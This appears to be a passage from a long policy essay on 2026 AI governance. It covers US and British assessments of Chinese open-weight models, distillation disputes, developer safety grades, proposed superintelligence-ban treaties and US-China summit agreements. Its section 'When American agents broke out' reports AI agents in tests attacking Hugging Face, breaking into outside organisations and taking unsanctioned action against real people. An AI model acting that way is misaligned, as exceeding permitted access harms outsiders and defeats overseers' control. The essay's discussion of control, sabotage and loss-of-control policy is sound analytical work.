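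The US government has been less open about American models. In June 2026, after press reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let publication continue. He praised CAISI's work on DeepSeek for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms." The next month, CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2 and a joint assessment with Britain of another Chinese model. A label based on accurate measurements can still be selective if the government mainly publishes measurements of foreign models.

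### How far behind the Chinese models are

To compare capabilities, CAISI borrows a method from exam statistics. It gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The model's probability of solving the task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fits the scores to thousands of results and converts them to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In spring 2026, CAISI (2026) gave 800 points to DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)).

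CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it chose its tests in advance and included some that developers had never seen. Keeping those tests secret makes them hard to train for, but it also makes them hard for DeepSeek to check. CAISI's findings on price became more favorable to DeepSeek. In 2025 it found that a comparable American model was 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's on average. In 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it considered comparable.

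Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked only at hacking ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), it estimated that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro trailed closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro was about five months behind. In a long simulated attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older, but V4 Pro did worse than a model released seven months before it, so the estimated range understates V4 Pro's lag on that test. UK AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the large jump that two closed American models made in April 2026.

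If capability alone made a developer irresponsible, American companies would deserve the label first, so the argument against the Chinese models has to depend on who can control them.

### Why nobody can recall an open model

According to UK AISI, the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it permanently loses these options. Users can remove the safeguards, copy the model and run it where nobody can monitor them. UK AISI still sees benefits in open models, because a hospital or a small company can keep its data on its own machines without worrying that a supplier will change or discontinue the model. Researchers also need access to weights for some kinds of safety work.

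The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the two institutes' tests of a new Moonshot model in July, shortly before the company planned to publish its weights. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies best to small, poorly protected organizations. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The American models also ran without their outer safeguards in these tests, but their public versions have them. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights under a custom license. Moonshot could sue a user who breaks the license, if it can identify them, but it cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

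In *Import AI 465* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, contrasts "the controllable frontier" with "the lawless openly diffused frontier." The first phrase describes the kind of models Anthropic sells. "Lawless" suggests wrongdoing, although publishing model weights is generally legal in both the United States and China.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the best-known case for open models in a public letter in July 2024. He argued that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect, that open models keep a few companies from controlling the technology, and that closing American models would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal the weights. The last argument is weaker than he suggested, because theft might give a model to one capable government, while publication gives it to everyone. Outside scrutiny also improves the next version of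 a model more than the copies already in circulation. His worry about concentrated power is harder to dismiss, especially for countries that cannot train frontier models themselves.

Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta had commercial reasons to release its models. The company earned its money from advertising, so it could give models away without losing its main income, and it did not want to depend on a competitor's technology. A year later Zuckerberg, the leading American advocate of open models, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which ones it opened.

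### The distillation accusations

American developers also object to how some Chinese models became so good. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, violating its terms of service and regional access limits. According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google said in the same month that others had distilled their models too.

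Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, so its complaint is about deception and lack of permission. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over where theft ends and normal industry practice begins. American developers have trained their own models on a great deal of writing without asking the authors, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. That doesn't excuse fraudulent accounts, but it makes respect for other people's property a poor basis for calling American developers responsible and Chinese ones irresponsible.

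The US government took up the accusation in April 2026. A House committee approved a bill that would put the responsible companies on a public list and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The next day Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). A summit between Trump and Xi was due three weeks later, The Next Web reported. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the memo as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about Chinese open-source models. The accusations could be accurate even if that unease prompted the government to act.

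Copying a model is also a different offense from releasing a dangerous one. A developer may copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, but it can still choose to add its own. If Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distilling American models, an American slowdown would slow them as well. That would weaken the American companies' argument that restraint at home would let China take the lead.

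### When American agents broke out

The most serious known loss of control in 2026 involved an American developer. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability, and METR, an independent evaluation group, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests that people had set up wrongly. Google's and Meta's agents reportedly entered outside systems too. UK AISI, itself an evaluator, disclosed that agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

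These incidents are a serious problem for Clark's distinction. OpenAI had the monitoring and the off switch that Moonshot gives up when it publishes weights, and its agents still attacked outsiders. Control did help afterward, because OpenAI could contain its own agents, whereas nobody could have shut down every copy of an open model.

Chinese developers have not published comparable disclosures. Their agents may have caused less trouble because they are less capable, or the companies may have had incidents and kept quiet. Their silence does not establish either a clean record or a cover-up. Judging OpenAI and Anthropic more harshly than a silent competitor merely because they published what happened would be unfair, and it would encourage every company to disclose less.

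### The same criteria for everyone

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators. They gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Mistral finished last, although the European Union has a stricter AI law than the United States or China. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba scored slightly better than xAI overall, and better than Meta on current harms. The top four companies were all American, and no Chinese developer scored above D-minus.

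The table adds Moonshot, which the panel did not grade. "Missing" means that the information is missing and does not count against the developer.

| Developer | Panel's grade | Published safety framework | Outside testing | Agents entered outside systems in 2026 | Release policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | Yes | Before release | Disclosed | Closed |
| OpenAI (US) | C | Yes | Before release | Disclosed | Mostly closed |
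| Google DeepMind (US) | C | Yes | Before release | Reported | Closed flagships, smaller open models |
| Meta (US) | D+ | Yes | Rewards for finding flaws; other testing missing | Reported | Open and closed |
| xAI (US) | F | Yes | Missing | Missing | Mostly closed, some older models open |
| Mistral (France) | F | No full framework | Missing | Missing | Open and closed |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | No | By CAISI and UK AISI, after release | Missing | Mostly open |
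| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | No | By CAISI, for censorship; other testing missing | Missing | Open and closed |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | No | By CAISI and UK AISI, after release | Missing | Open |
| Moonshot (China) | Not graded | Missing | By CAISI and UK AISI, just before the weights came out | Missing | Open, custom license |

The grades reflect evidence only up to June 3, so the July incidents did not count against OpenAI or Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns against superintelligence, and its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition. Many of the other indicators, like the texts for governments, favor those with the money and staff to publish policies and test results.

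A published framework also guarantees less than it appears to. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause if their models came close to dangerous thresholds. xAI has a framework too, but the panel found no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions.

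Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, published a framework with warning levels and red lines for severe risks. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have still not published frameworks of their own. The panel attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation, and calls deferring entirely to the government "complete passivity" toward the most extreme risks. Chinese regulators require tests before a public launch, but these mostly concern content, and outsiders rarely see the results.

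Z.ai and Mistral both promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Two years later, the panel was urging both to publish a full one. American officials regularly warn businesses about Chinese models but have not warned in the same way about Mistral.

### Bans and public shaming

Some governments have restricted Chinese AI for reasons that had little to do with catastrophic risk. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app over its handling of personal data. The regulator had already applied the same standard to an American company in 2023, when it temporarily blocked ChatGPT. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025 on national security grounds, which depend much more than privacy concerns do on where a company is based.

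By November 2026 the Trump administration was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Reuters' sources in The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, for example, would have to say that Alibaba's Qwen powers its customer service agent. The Reuters report calls this a "name and shame" campaign. It is a good example of stigma as an easy substitute for regulation. Officials have stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies.

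The stigma hasn't kept customers away. In October the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. A US government website even used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

### Risk, rank or nationality

Defenders of the label "irresponsible" can point out that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish capable models with weak safeguards, and that nobody can take the models back. UK AISI bases its conclusion on these facts and describes the problem as open weights, without suggesting that the developers' nationality makes it worse. The US government also sometimes acts against American companies, as it did with its export-control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5.

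Critics can answer that the consequences depend on nationality. The proposed disclosure rule would apply to Qwen but not to Muse Glimmer, Meta's open-weight model, or to Nvidia's Nemotron, even though anyone can strip the safeguards from those too. American officials could reply that Beijing can pressure a Chinese company and that American businesses could come to depend on that company. This is an ordinary security argument and may be a good one, but it would justify calling DeepSeek a risky supplier whether or not DeepSeek was careless.

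Commercial motives fit both readings. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies have used fear of China to win defense contracts and oppose regulation. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan. Meta, which has given its own models away, funded a group that ran advertisements warning that the United States was in an AI race with China. Anthropic competes against cheaper models. On tasks that both could solve reliably, UK AISI paid $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and estimated that GLM-5.2 would cost $6.12.

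Chinese developers also profit from openness. They have fewer advanced chips and are less trusted abroad, but they can win users by letting customers run models on their own servers. Z.ai's market value rose from about $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, according to CAISI. Openness suits companies that are behind in any country, while a company with the best model can usually earn more by selling access to it. A stigma on open weights would therefore mainly affect companies that are behind.

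A fair test of why a developer is called irresponsible would hold capability and openness constant and change only its nationality. Suppose an American company published an open model as capable as Kimi K3, with safeguards as weak. The label would depend on risk if officials required businesses to disclose their use of the model and testers published its faults as prominently as Kimi K3's, but on nationality if officials praised it as an American alternative. Now suppose a Chinese developer kept its best model closed, published a safety framework and let foreign testers examine the model before release. If American officials still called the developer irresponsible, its conduct would no longer explain the label.

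## Rights and duties in proposed superintelligence bans

A limit on computing is the same number in every country, so officials would find it harder to apply differently depending on a developer's nationality than a label like "irresponsible." The most detailed proposal for banning superintelligence relies on such limits. But the main proposals give very few states the power to set the limits, check compliance and punish violations.

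### The statement of October 2025

The best-known call for a ban leaves such questions open. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people signed (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). They included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. Two prominent Chinese scientists at Tsinghua University also signed: Andrew Yao, another Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu. The chief executives of the leading American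 developers did not sign.

The Chinese signatures make it harder to dismiss the statement as an American attempt to slow China, although neither man speaks for his government. The statement doesn't name or exempt any country. It also doesn't specify which scientists have to agree or which public has to consent. If most Americans wanted superintelligence and most Indians did not, it would give no way to decide between them.

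### One ban, two managers

Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted a full treaty text in November 2025. Under Article I, no party may develop or deploy superintelligence or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so. Because nobody knows how close is too close, each party must also prevent work that would "materially advance" toward it. Unlike the NPT, the article creates no privileged category of states, so the United States and China would have to stop along with everyone else.

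The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. It prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs permission and may use only approved techniques. Training below 10^22 is unrestricted. The draft caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. To make cheating difficult, it would require owners to place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility that inspectors can enter.

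The inequality is that the United States and China run the system. They are at first the only members of the Executive Council, which appoints and can recall the head of the technical body that handles the daily work. Either country can veto that body's decisions. A French developer planning a run of 10^23 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors present in its data center. An American developer would need the same two approvals, but one of the inspectors would be from its own country. The technical body must also give the United States and China everything it learns, unfiltered, a right no other party has.

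The other parties also have little say over the rules. The Council can amend the agreement by consensus among its members and need not adopt the other parties' recommendations. Even the NPT requires a majority of all its parties to approve an amendment. The two managers do take on more than the others. They pay the regular budget and, because they have the largest AI industries, give up the most future training. Bull would have seen this as privileges in return for duties.

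Their privileges matter most when one of them is the suspect. A surprise inspection requires consensus in the Council, so China could block an inspection of a suspected Chinese site, and the United States could do the same for an American one. France would have no veto. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty the suspect cannot veto an inspection. The draft has other ways to catch a great power, including permanent monitoring of declared data centers, asylum for whistleblowers and a promise not to interfere with other countries' satellites. These could expose a violation, but the Council could not punish it without the violator's agreement.

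The same two countries could also loosen the ban for themselves. The head of the technical body may authorize runs above the ceiling for purposes such as medicine or safety testing, subject to the Council's veto, and the Council can raise the ceiling itself. If Washington and Beijing later decided that a joint project was safe enough, they could approve it without asking anyone else. The agreement would have bound everyone at first, but it would now have two privileged members, much as the NPT has five.

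### Whose work would stop

To see whom the numbers affect, it helps to apply them to models that developers have actually trained. Developers do not always publish their computing totals, but a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Mistral's Small 3, for example, has 24 billion parameters, and the company reportedly trained it on about 8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (24 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12), or about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly above the ceiling.

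The table's figures for OpenAI and DeepSeek come from Scher and colleagues, and the rest are estimates based on the rule of thumb. Apertus is a pair of open models that two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released with the national supercomputing center in 2025.

| Developer and model | Approximate training (FLOP) | A new run of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | Prohibited |
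| DeepSeek, V3 | 3 × 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Mistral, Small 3 | 1.2 × 10^24 | Prohibited, narrowly |
| Swiss universities, Apertus 70B | 6 × 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Swiss universities, Apertus 8B | 7 × 10^23 | Allowed with American and Chinese approval |
| A university lab using 16 H100s for a week | 10^22 | At the limit for unsupervised work |

The ban would stop a public university project as surely as it would stop OpenAI. But it would rule out far more of OpenAI's work, because gpt-oss-120B was a small model by the company's standards. On the assumptions Scher and colleagues use, a developer with 100,000 H100s would reach the ceiling in less than three hours. A university with 100 H100s would need about four months, and one with 16 would need two years.

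By Scher and colleagues' count, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Their developers could keep running and selling them and would not have to share them, while a country without such a model could no longer train one. Like the naval ratios of 1922, an equal limit would turn a lead on one date into a lasting advantage. The advantage would be smaller than it sounds, since many of these models are open and anyone can use them. Scher and colleagues also list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan, because American companies could no longer extend it.

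For a typical university, the research rules could matter more than the limit on computing. The draft restricts work that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, however little computing the work itself needs. A doctoral student who found a better training method on eight chips could break the agreement. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in sensitive fields and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues also expect stigma to help, because most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed, and would avoid work that society no longer accepts. Because this stigma would fall on individuals, it could affect scientists in California or Hangzhou even when nobody could punish their governments.

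They restrict research because a fixed ceiling on computation weakens as methods improve. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take only 10^22 after about 4.2 years, because 3^4.2 is roughly 100. Anyone could then train it without supervision. If research continued despite the ban, the Council would have to keep lowering the thresholds, and each reduction would extend inspection, which would already cover the large developers, to smaller companies and poorer universities.

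The same limit would apply to military data centers, but the draft allows lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues concede that the lighter inspection could hurt the agreement if others thought it unfair. Any party could ask for it, though the countries with the largest armed forces and intelligence services would have the most sites to protect.

### Countries that stay out

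Although a treaty normally binds only the states that join it, this draft would also constrain non-parties. By default, parties would refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make those chips. Selling them other advanced chips, including the processors in phones and laptops, would require the technical body's authorization. Non-parties could still rent monitored computing power in member countries, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could withdraw this access too.

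A country that wants a modern economy would therefore almost have to join. The NPT also rewards members with civilian nuclear trade, but a country can manage without reactors more easily than without chips. Governments that joined on these terms would consent in Simpson's minimal sense of recognizing a political fact.

A non-party that trained a large model anyway would face worse than an export ban. Under the draft's definitions, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. If there is credible evidence of such an attempt, any party may take "Protective Actions," which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. Except in an emergency, these are meant as a last resort after measures such as sanctions. The attacker must publicly explain its actions, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat is gone. It may not use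 the attack to seize territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

If Switzerland stayed out and its universities trained another model the size of Apertus 70B, the draft would presume that they were building superintelligence. Other states would be unlikely to bomb the supercomputer in Lugano in response. A country with fewer friends could be less confident of avoiding an attack, and the draft would give it no more protection than it gives Switzerland.

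These measures also apply to members and, on paper, to the United States and China. A small state could lawfully sabotage an American data center if it had the evidence and the means, but few small states have the means. The Council reviews each action afterward, but it works by consensus, so a member that had bombed someone without good reason could veto the finding against itself. As with past strikes on nuclear sites, strong states would do most of the enforcing, so weak states would have the most reason to fear it.

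### Sabotage for superpowers, denial for outcasts

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) instead assumes that great powers will not agree to stop. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI development at Meta. They argue that armed forces want the dangerous capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without a way to verify a treaty, each side would suspect the other and continue development.

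Hendrycks and colleagues think fear of sabotage could restrain superpowers instead. If one state tried to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, or risked losing control of one, its rivals would disable the project. They might begin with spying, then secretly corrupt the training or attack the cooling systems, and as a last resort fire missiles at the data center. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. They doubt that any state could protect its project, because burying a large data center would take several extra years and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff.

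"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends nonproliferation for "rogue actors," which it defines as terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, guard the parameters of dangerous models and forbid the open release of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. According to the paper's appendix, deterrence is meant to constrain the intent of superpowers, and nonproliferation is meant to constrain the capabilities of rogue actors. The paper's reason for the difference is that rogue actors are less predictable. That is persuasive about terrorists, who have no data centers to threaten. Applied to states, it is the argument about maturity that Gusterson criticized, and the paper refers to "more responsible states" without giving a test for which states qualify.

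This plan resembles the NPT, which Hendrycks and colleagues invoke as a precedent, in that strong states keep the dangerous technology and manage one another while denying it to others. But the NPT covers nearly every non-nuclear state, whereas this plan denies chips only to pariahs. The plan doesn't make clear what states that are neither superpowers nor pariahs, such as Germany and Brazil, may build. They could buy chips if the sellers' governments licensed the sale, but they would lack the power to sabotage an American or Chinese project that endangered them.

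The NPT also gave weaker states commitments they could hold the nuclear powers to, above all the promise to negotiate disarmament. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as an advantage that mutual sabotage needs no treaty, but without one Brazil would have no text to cite. They hope the standoff will eventually give way to slow development of superintelligence under multilateral supervision, with negotiated sharing of the benefits. That depends on the great powers finding it convenient later, and the nuclear powers still have their arsenals decades after promising to negotiate disarmament.

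The plan could be harsher on the great powers than the NPT, under which nobody sabotages a nuclear arsenal because its owner has failed to disarm. Credible threats of sabotage might stop the United States or China more reliably than a treaty article would. But a government that held back only because it expected a cyberattack would be acting from prudence rather than observing a taboo, and it would start again when its defenses improved.

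The two plans overlap, because Scher and colleagues also rely on sabotage as a last resort. Their plan sets the limit in advance, as a number of computing operations that inspectors can check. Under mutual sabotage, each superpower decides for itself when a rival's project has become intolerable, which leaves much more room for an attack based on a mistake.

### Who gains from leaving

Bans also differ in how they end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the exit terms that a computing limit would need, assuming that China and the NATO countries have signed and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. The great powers would then stay in the agreement mainly because breaking it would harm their reputations, so the agreement would rely heavily on stigma. But Finke points out that a good reputation is valuable only as long as states with advanced AI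 still gain from trading with states that lack it, and nobody knows whether they will. The country closest to superintelligence might have the least need for a good reputation.

Finke surveyed earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found that none states what achievement would end it. He recommends a five-year term for an AI agreement, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limit. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the term by two years or let the agreement end.

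A fixed term gives weaker states the bargaining power that non-nuclear states gave up in 1995, because everyone has to negotiate again when it ends. It also helps the states that would restart fastest. As Finke notes, developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the five years preparing, and the best prepared would be those with the most chips and data. He also finds problems with letting the limit rise once a condition is met. If the condition were that AI had stopped causing serious incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an incident. If it were that a global AI project existed, any state whose participation was essential could block the change by staying out.

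Finke would also let a party leave early, in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He has in mind a non-signatory that used to be far behind and has just bought enough chips for a training run at the limit. The fastest a frontier data center has been built so far is about four months, so signatories who gave notice when building began would be free to train again by the time it finished. The clause thus protects the lead of the strongest signatories. A small signatory could leave on the same terms, but without frontier data centers it could do little with that freedom. Finke would drop early withdrawal if no such outsider existed, and he cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which no party could leave before the end of 1936.

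The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would be much harder to leave. It has no end date, and a departing state must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before it goes. Afterward it could face Protective Actions like any other outsider. These terms would be enough to keep a middle power in, but nobody could force the United States to ship its data centers abroad, and Scher and colleagues admit that penalties did not stop even North Korea.

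Proposals for a ban mention some ways to penalize a great power for leaving. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centers, so that either could shut down the other's chips. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses. Or the two powers could keep important hardware in third countries, which could seize it if one of them left. A treaty with such measures would depend much less on reputation.

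### What an equal ban would need

The November 2025 draft treats parties mostly equally, since the same ceilings apply to everyone, but it gives special powers to the United States and China by name. To make the treaty more equal, drafters could let all parties vote on amendments and elect some Council members, and have inspectors from third countries approve training runs. They could also require the owners of models trained before the ban to offer access to countries that can no longer train their own. Otherwise the states that moved first would keep a benefit that the others could no longer obtain.

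Numerical limits are harder to apply unequally, because an inspector who counts chips has less room for prejudice than an official who judges character. Officials would still have to use judgment wherever the text relies on words like "credible evidence" or allows exceptions. The technical body could publish its reasons for each approval and exemption, so that a Brazilian developer whose request it refused could compare its case with an American one. Sensitive military sites in every country would also need to meet a single standard, probably with more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors.

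Equal enforcement is the hardest provision to write. At a minimum, no state should vote on an inspection or a penalty in its own case, and any party should be able to request an inspection without the Council's permission. Shared control of chips would go further. If a group of countries held the licenses needed to run the chips, weaker states could penalize a great power immediately without using force. But the technology is immature, and Scher and colleagues expect that chip controls able to resist a capable government would take another two to five years to develop. It's also hard to imagine the United States or China letting a committee of small states turn off computers that their hospitals and banks depend on.

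### The case for an unequal start

That reluctance is the best argument for accepting some inequality. A fair treaty that the United States and China refuse to sign would restrain neither of the countries most able to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues therefore start with these two, which would first issue joint declarations and exchange information, then test inspections before the full agreement takes effect. Each would trust its own intelligence services more than an international agency, and a two-member council can change a threshold faster than a conference of 190 countries.

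They also estimate how soon a competitor would catch up under each arrangement. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years, which could be used to bring in everyone else. The small group that could cause the harm would have to stop first, so the most powerful would also sacrifice the most early on. The NPT instead placed the early sacrifice on states without nuclear weapons.

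This justifies only some of the rights the draft gives the two countries. They plausibly need to control when the ban begins and to be sure that others cannot add to their obligations without their consent. A right to veto inspections of themselves is harder to defend, because it would protect them if they broke the treaty, and their violations are the most important to catch. The United States has accepted the principle of surprise inspections for chemical weapons, though it gave its president the power to refuse them.

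Privileges that begin as temporary tend to last. The United Nations Charter provided for a conference to review its terms, and the General Assembly was due to consider calling one by its tenth session, in 1955. No such conference has met, and the five permanent members still have their vetoes. Weaker states that accept American and Chinese control at the start of an AI agreement would be safer if that control lapsed on a fixed date unless a majority of all the parties voted to renew it.

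## What the United States and China have done, and how others respond

The United States and China already treat AI as something for the two of them to manage, though no treaty gives them that role. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. Over the same months, the US government decided which foreigners could use American chips and models, in one case overnight.

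### From Beijing to Shenzhen

After the May summit in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would set up a "protocol", mainly to keep AI models from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue. Neither side mentioned a limit on what its own companies could build.

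When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Beijing saw it as an attempt to contain China. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). A state newspaper called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook." These objections had some basis, because Amodei wanted China to cooperate on safety while the United States kept advanced chips from it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what such cooperation would look like for Beijing. But the Chinese replies criticized Amodei's terms and did not address whether China would slow down on better ones.

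Trump was just as suspicious. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he told reporters after Xi's visit to Washington later that month, according to CBS News. He put the American lead at a year or more, while CAISI estimated about eight months. Both governments suspected that calls for restraint were meant to hold their own country back. That makes a stigma hard to establish, because a government has little reason to feel ashamed if it thinks its accusers want to overtake it.

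The September summit produced the Super Intelligence Dialogue and a plan for a channel to report AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the governments would likely use the channel if an AI agent in one country broke into computers in the other. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. By late November they had agreed only in principle to explore the arrangement, and its scope was still unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

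The channel would connect only the United States and China. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals, but it would receive no information through this channel after a similar incident. This fits Bull's theory that great powers manage their relations with each other first, though the theory also expects them to do something for other states.

The White House said the leaders had also agreed at the summit to call AI "super intelligence," a name Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" means fake. At the Shenzhen summit he called the technology "almost completely good." Campaigners who want to make "superintelligence" a shameful word now face a president who uses it as praise. His supporters may also take a proposal to ban superintelligence as a proposal to ban AI.

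Bessent came closest to the language of special responsibilities in a speech in New York on November 10. He said the two countries had to reconcile "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership," and he expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer coordination to ensure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting left out the chip restrictions.

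### One limit on themselves

The day after the meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This agreement goes further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the Trump-Xi talks includes it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes.

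It is also hard to see what either country gave up, since few presidents or generals would want a machine to start a major operation on its own. The difficult cases arise during a battle, when a commander with seconds to decide may simply approve whatever the software recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that this could happen without clear limits on which decisions people must make. The commander's approval would still mean that a human was "involved." *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the US military plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

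In the interview where he announced the agreement, Bessent said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. He called those models dangerous and said the American companies' lead was the best defense against them. But four months earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. People may well be using Chinese models in cyberattacks, but Bessent described a danger that developers in both countries create as if it were only foreign. The civilizational view of taboos predicts this kind of statement.

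Most of the measures that carry legal force restrict other people.

| Measure | Whom it limits | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| "Protocol" on non-state actors, May 2026 | Groups outside both governments | None yet |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Nobody; the two governments would share information | None yet |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | The United States and China | None; unwritten |
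| American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | All foreign nationals | Binding for 18 days |
| American rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | Mainly Chinese companies and their suppliers | Binding |

### Who may have the chips and the models

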